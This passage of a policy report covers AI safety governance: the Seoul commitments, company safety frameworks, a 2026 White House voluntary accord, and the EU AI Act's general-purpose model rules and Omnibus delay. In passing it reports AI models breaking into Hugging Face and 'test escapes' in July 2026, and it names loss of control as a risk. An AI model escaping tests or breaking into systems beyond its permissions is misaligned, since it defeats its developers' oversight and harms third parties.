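The Seoul promises were more precise. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. It would publish all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By March 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. So the deadline probably had some effect, though eight of the 20 signatories were still missing from METR's count.

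Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed that such promises leave companies much room for interpretation. Google made the model public some weeks before it published the safety documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no authority had the power to settle the dispute.

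### Safety frameworks and how companies loosen them

A typical safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. It decides what test results would suggest that a model has this ability, and which safeguards the model would then need. It tests the model during and after training. If the results suggest that the model has the ability, the company has to put the safeguards in place before releasing it, and under some frameworks before training it further.

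This can work. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with such weapons.

But a company can also loosen its own framework, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Even so, how careful OpenAI promises to be now depends partly on its least careful rival. Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause.

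A company should be able to correct its framework when it learns something new, and a threshold set in 2023 may have been wrong. But the people who decide whether a change corrects an error or retreats from a commitment also gain from a faster release.

### Evidence from autumn 2026

Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that on 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI announced it was holding back a model called Astra 6.1 because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests. This is about the best evidence for self-regulation from 2026, because no federal law required the delay and OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its developer conference. Altman said on television the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all.

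The same day, however, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

The same company thus overrode its safety staff early in the year, went through a public scandal, and then listened to the staff in September. Internal controls may work much better under public scrutiny just after an accident than when a launch is late and nobody is watching. It is hard to be sure from two episodes, and outsiders hear about a release that was held back much more often than about a model that barely passed.

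Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models. In November METR reviewed the August report and found that it had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which had access to internal data for this assessment, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The understatement may not have been deliberate, because this kind of acceleration is hard to measure, but it concerned one of the July signatories' main worries.

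METR's work is a good argument for outside auditors. A fairly small nonprofit did useful work once Anthropic cooperated, although Trump had told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and accepting an unflattering result. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers to speed up. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR for much of the conclusion, and another company could have refused access.

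### The arguments for and against self-regulation

The accord's most obvious advantage is speed. It took about a week to agree, while the EU needed more than three years to pass the AI Act. Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made the House AI task force's legislative proposals obsolete, and a law that prescribed particular tests could become obsolete too. But the comparison with the EU slightly overstates the accord's advantage, because the accord was quick to agree partly because it contained so little to disagree about, and the first deadlines took another nine weeks.

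Defenders also stress expertise and flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and points out that companies need this freedom to improve safety as well as capabilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case and praises the accord's flexibility, including letting companies choose their own auditors. Companies know their models best, and an auditor who suits a chatbot developer may not suit Nvidia. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and without a common standard it is hard to tell whether a company passed its audit on merit or because the auditor was lenient.

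Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out models of risk with the industry. The example supports the critics at least as much, because financial regulators had legal powers over the banks and could therefore cooperate with them from a strong position. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks choose whether to accept its supervision. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, ended this voluntary scheme during the crash of September 2008 and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

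Londono says the FTC might be able to enforce the accord. The agency can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might act against one that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor. Vaguer promises would be harder to enforce. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord uses "should" throughout, and it is hard to prove that a company lied about something it only said it should do.

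AI Central also suspects regulatory capture in the accord. On this view, the signatories already have all four layers, so a statute based on the accord would cost them nothing and burden smaller rivals. This is plausible but overstated. Rugaber and colleagues found only that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to, and an auditor and a board committee cost little compared with training a frontier model.

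The critics' best argument is still the one about competition and harm to outsiders. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, gives it as his reason for wanting legal liability and regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that it is wise to trust self-policing so much when better models will make the next break-in more serious. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes a purely moral agreement between the two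 men harder to trust, although it is legal and proves nothing about the accord.

Some signatories don't think the accord is enough either. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits compulsory.

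## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord already had legal duties in Europe that overlapped with much of it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and by then many of those models will have few users.

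### How these models got into the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. It followed European product-safety law and sorted AI systems by intended use. A program for ranking job applicants would face strict rules because of what employers do with it. But a model that can rank applicants, write poems and fix software has no single intended use, and its developer may never learn what other companies have built with it. Smuha's legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) links the later addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

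The Council had noticed the gap slightly earlier. Its negotiating position extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. Ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the Parliament endorsed its own position on 14 June 2023 (European Sources Online), chatbots had become a major political issue. The Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of the underlying models, whatever their customers used them for.

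In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany each had a startup, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would compete with the American companies, and both startups had lobbied against the duties. The harm a model does often depends on how people use it, which supports the three governments' position, but a small company that builds a product on someone else's model can't repair a flaw in weights it has no access to.

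Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. Providers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, mostly to document and disclose, and providers of the most powerful models would also have safety duties. The compromise combined the binding rules and fines sought by the Parliament with the three governments' preference for codes of practice as the main way to comply. President Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating faster and harder than its competitors, but all 27 governments later approved the text.

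The Council's voting rules probably helped the rules for general-purpose models pass. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, but they still needed a fourth country. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block a bill.

### Getting into the upper tier, and out of it

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which Article 51 of the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption under Article 52 by submitting arguments with its notification to the Commission. It must show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. It might argue, for example, that an inefficiently trained model performs well below the frontier.

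If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heavier duties end as soon as the developer hears the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so a weak rebuttal doesn't delay them.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives some of the criteria, including test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The developer of a designated model may ask for a new assessment after six months, but only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date.

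### What developers have to do

The duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering a model through an interface, as a download or in the company's own app counts as putting it on the market.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
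|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

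The documentation covers the model's design, training, test methods, test results and energy use. The authorities see it only on request. The training summary is public, mainly so that copyright holders can find out whether a company is likely to have used their work.

The open-source exemption in Article 53 applies only if the licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. The developer of a powerful open model may therefore have to deal with the risks before releasing it.

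Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers themselves. In the Commission's view, they do so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the cutoff for adapting it is about 1.3 × 10^25. Very few companies would use that much computation to adapt a model, since the adaptation alone would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

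Article 55 contains the safety duties. Providers must evaluate a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by having testers attack it to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

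The article doesn't list tests a model must pass or set a limit on acceptable risk. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but a company and the Commission could disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to release.

Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of research and testing before release. The Commission says that some duties apply during the development of models intended for the market, and that it expects developers to start talking to the AI Office early. The test escapes of July 2026 made the question of how the Act applies before release urgent.

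### The Code of Practice

Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it after taking comments from around 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil-society groups. The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

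The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, define in advance what risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It must file an initial incident report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

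As in California, the company chooses its own risk limits, but it has to explain them to a regulator that can demand more information and test the model. The White House accord has neither such a regulator nor reporting deadlines.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

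A company that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Until August 2026 the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. But only a formal European standard, not the code, can create a legal presumption that a company complies. Meta has the same legal duties as Google and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way, so it may well face more questions.

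### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical discussions with providers. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.

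If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't see the test questions and prepare the model for them.

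If the evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can then request under Article 93 that the provider reduce that risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider may instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined.

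These steps could take many months, so the July rules include a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the EU comes to an emergency stop, but the Commission might struggle to use it against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

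Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. It can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to act, according to the rules as published on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

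### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below this level, the €15 million limit applies and can be much harsher relative to the company's size. A startup with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of a year's sales, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

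For the larger company, €1.5 billion is about 11 days' turnover. If its managers saw a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be €300 million, and they might accept that to release a model ahead of a rival. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, a year's exclusion from that market would cost it €10 billion in sales, more than six times the maximum fine. The power to withdraw a model is therefore likely to be the stronger deterrent, provided companies believe the Commission would use it against a product that many European businesses depend on.

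### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong because the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August.

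Some of the requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that these went to developers of some of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the companies. Some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months, so the lack of a request doesn't mean that the Commission has cleared a company.

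The other requests concerned copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. These companies had not published the required summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Many companies that had published something had given only sketchy information.

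The requests show that companies were slow to comply while the Commission could not punish them. Publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties in the Act, since it requires no safety research and the Commission supplies a template. But more than 30 companies had not satisfied the AI Office a year after the duty took effect. Some may have been small firms that didn't realise the rules covered them. Others may have worried that a good summary would help copyright holders sue.

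Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a stage before any formal investigation. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a further request, which the company risks a fine for ignoring. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a legal right to complain about its provider, which may help a small regulator find problems it would otherwise miss.

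### Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold

When negotiators chose the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, it covered only a handful of companies. The Commission later estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, a modest sum for a large AI company in 2026. Bertuzzi's forecast of tens of models above the threshold suggests that it is now too low to distinguish frontier models from others.

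Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The version of the Act in force since 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the US state laws and free the AI Office from dealing with many middling models, but it could also exclude a very capable model that a company had trained efficiently or distilled from a larger one. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it, whereas a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission. A low threshold mainly means some paperwork for companies and some extra work for the AI Office, and a company with a mediocre model can rebut the presumption. A threshold that is too low is therefore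 probably safer than one that is too high, as long as the AI Office has the staff to sort the important models from the rest.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

It is doubtful whether the AI Office has enough staff to enforce these rules. The office told Soares in July that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. More than three times as many people at Anthropic alone signed the July appeal. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

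If 40 models were above the threshold, the safety team would have fewer than one person for each, and a thorough evaluation of one frontier model could take several specialists weeks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Act allows this, because the Commission may evaluate models but doesn't have to evaluate all of them.

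The AI Office's staff could also do more with outside help. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance, including the evaluation of AI agents. But outside evaluators must be independent of the companies they assess. The Commission looks at an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the people who know these models best.

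### What the critics want

Safety groups mostly worry that the Commission won't use its powers. Shortly before enforcement began, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, asking them to act with "confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned the Commission not to neglect biological weapons and loss of control just because no visible accident had happened.

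Some of the impatience comes from business. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that Europe had met the break-in at Hugging Face with "silence". These companies often depend on other firms' models, so they have reason to want strict rules for those models' developers. However, Antonija Vojnović, who manages compliance at the technology company Span, told Help Net Security that people's awareness of how AI tools handle data may matter more than the Act's rules.

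The risk of a trade dispute with the United States also gives the Commission a reason to prefer quiet discussions to penalties, even when a penalty would be justified. Most leading frontier developers are American, so almost any large fine under the AI Act would carry that risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

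The large developers have objected more to the code than to the idea of safety duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Musk's xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is partly fair, because the final code appeared late and Article 55 is very general. But more certainty usually requires more detailed rules, and the code was meant to provide them.

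In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear, overlapped and would hold Europe back in the AI race. The Commission refused, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August, and Mistral signed the code. The companies had more success with the rules for high-risk uses.

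## The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

The European companies that had asked for a two-year suspension got a good part of it for "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends many parts of the AI Act, postponed most of the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply.

### What makes a system high-risk

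*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The first is to be part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, toy or lift. The second is to serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500 gives recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as examples, and the list also includes education, policing, migration and the courts. A system for a listed purpose can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task.

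The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, make the system accurate and secure, and enable people to oversee it. Before the system goes on sale, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. In some cases, an approved outside body carries out the assessment.

These rules apply to finished products rather than to the models inside them. A small program on a laptop can therefore be high-risk, while a frontier model becomes high-risk only when someone builds it into a product for hiring or another listed use. The typical harm is an unfair loan refusal or a wrong diagnosis rather than a large-scale cyberattack.

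### From proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other guidance. Once the Commission confirmed that these were ready, developers of systems for the listed uses would have six months to comply, and developers of AI in regulated products would have twelve. Without that confirmation, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

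The Council and the Parliament wanted fixed dates. As Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, the Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9. Both chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they rule out an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that everything was ready, the rules for listed uses would have applied from July, five months sooner than they now will.

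Negotiators failed to reach a deal in late April because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached one on 7 May. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), leaves AI in machinery mostly to the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

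| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
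| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement could permanently exempt some products. The rules won't apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market when they start, unless the developer significantly changes its design. The exemption also covers copies of the same type and model sold later. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years. Under the old timetable, the same program would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many software companies change their products too often to keep the exemption, but it still gives them a reason to release products before the rules start and delay significant design changes.

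The delay also affects articles that legislators did not postpone. In a presentation to member states, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the relevant chapter applies. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, therefore has no practical effect yet.

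### The ban on sexual images without consent

The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, after manipulated sexual images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok appeared there. The Council and the Parliament's committees both added a ban to the Omnibus in March. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, said that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to address the problem, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

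The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system made to produce this material, or one that predictably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image generator with weak filters could therefore be illegal. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for developers of general-purpose models.

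On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still drafts, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The EU was willing to start enforcing a serious prohibition before the guidance was final, and less than nine months after the Council had backed the ban. This somewhat weakens the argument that the high-risk rules had to wait for guidance, although a ban on one kind of image is much easier for a developer to understand than a general duty to make a medical device accurate.

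### Late standards and missing authorities

The lack of technical standards is the best supported of the proposed causes of the delay. A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into technical steps that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in 2023. In a newsletter post, Adam Leon Smith attributes their slow development to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and the lack of any counterpart in existing international work for some of the Act's requirements.

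In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts that did well in public consultation skip the formal vote, a measure they called exceptional and temporary. The change came too late to meet the original deadline. The standards bodies adopted the standard on quality management, one of the most important, on 12 July 2026. The EU recognised it only on 14 October, ten weeks after the rules would have started, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required them by February 2026, but they were still drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

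Late standards made it harder to comply but not impossible. In a December 2025 presentation, the Commission reminded member states that standards are voluntary and that companies can meet the requirements without them. A large company can pay engineers and lawyers to work out its own method, while a small one may have to guess what the regulator will accept. The Commission also conceded in the presentation that the old timetable "did not match the time required" to put the rules into practice.

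Governments were also slow to appoint the national authorities that will enforce most of the high-risk rules. This matters most for products that need an outside check, because a national authority has to approve the body that does the checking. Without that authority, there may be nobody to issue a certificate. The new law's recitals, which set out its reasons, mention this problem but do not give the number of countries that were late, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay it explains. The late governments also had an interest in the postponement, which they voted on in the Council, because it gave them more time.

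### Competitiveness, lobbying and American pressure

In a 2024 report on the EU economy, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, argued that excessive regulation can hold European companies back against foreign rivals. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, cites the report in its introduction, along with repeated calls from EU heads of government for simpler rules. Competitiveness was therefore a declared motive for the whole package, but the recitals justify the new high-risk dates only by the delays to standards and authorities and the extra costs those delays would cause.

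The expected savings were modest. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It estimated that dropping their duty to train staff in AI would save about €223 million, but legislators kept a softer version of that duty. By comparison, the EU's information and communications industry produced €791 billion of value in 2022. The estimates cover paperwork and similar costs. They exclude both the loss of products that companies might have abandoned because of the rules, which worried Draghi's supporters more, and any harm to people whom the rules would have protected.

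The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. The claim about alternatives is hard to accept, because within a month the Commission was explaining to governments why it preferred a flexible start to moving the dates, and legislators then chose to move the dates.

Companies lobbied for a delay. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called it necessary and asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The final law uses those dates, but both were already in the Commission's proposal as the latest possible start, so the match does not prove that CCIA influenced the law. CCIA also asked for a year's grace on marking AI-generated content and got four months. Legislators rejected a request from European telecoms companies for the high-risk rules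 to start a year after the standards were ready, and one from SME United, which represents small firms, to link the start to the standards.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) urged legislators to pass the postponement separately and quickly. The industry association warned that combining it with other reforms would mean choosing "urgency over quality". Legislators kept the two together. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the wider package an unprecedented attack on digital rights and attributed it to the big technology companies. Companies' requests are on record, and many companies were pleased with the result, but this does not show that the delay depended on them, because the standards really were late.

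Of the proposed causes of the delay, American pressure has the weakest evidence. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* says that Washington raised concerns about the Act, but attributes this to unnamed media reports. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen denied that the EU was backing down. The recitals do not mention the United States, though officials would be unlikely to write such a reason into a law. The choice of rules to postpone is better evidence, because the EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, and postponed the high-risk rules, which affect many European makers of machines, medical devices and business software. If Washington did influence the Omnibus, it did not win relief from the rules where its largest AI companies most needed it.

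### Whether the delay was justified

According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the German technology lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the delay was inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 deadline. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, found the extension reasonable. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's notice of the final vote that the law extended some deadlines while preserving the Act's structure.

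Consumer and human rights groups thought the changes would reduce protection. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and said that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech thought they would weaken already weak transparency rules. Legislators partly addressed this complaint by restoring a simplified form of a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to delete. But a job applicant rejected by a program in 2027 will still have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, which don't require the developer to go through the Act's checks before selling the program.

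In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus makes mostly cosmetic changes, so the EU has only postponed the problem. She has a point about the risk of another delay. The new dates are fixed, and if important standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument again.

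Some postponement was probably unavoidable, at least for products that need an outside certificate. The case for delaying every duty by at least a year is weaker, because legislators could have started with duties that depend less on technical standards, such as keeping records and putting a competent person in charge of oversight. The exemption for systems already on sale is also hard to defend as just a correction of the timetable, since every month of delay lets more systems qualify for it.

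### Why the rules for general-purpose models kept their date

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine the developers of these models also began on schedule. The Omnibus is therefore poor evidence that the EU has retreated from regulating frontier AI. It even gave the AI Office more work, including supervising many AI products whose developer also makes the underlying model.

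Businesses had asked for relief from both sets of rules, so opposition alone doesn't explain why only one was postponed. The rules for general-purpose models cover far fewer companies, and the AI Office could enforce them without waiting for 27 governments to appoint authorities. These rules also lacked harmonised standards, but their code of practice was ready just in time. They had already applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and withdrawing a rule that already applies is politically harder than postponing one that does not yet apply.

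Until December 2027, a company that builds a new credit-scoring product on another firm's frontier model does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, even though it decides how the product will judge borrowers. The model's developer already has duties under the Act and can be fined for neglecting them.

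## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

While the EU was finishing the AI Act, California came close to adopting a strict law on frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate a day later, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No American state has a frontier law as strict today, though California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder ones.

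### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, the bill required a developer to write a safety plan, secure the weights and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026 the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

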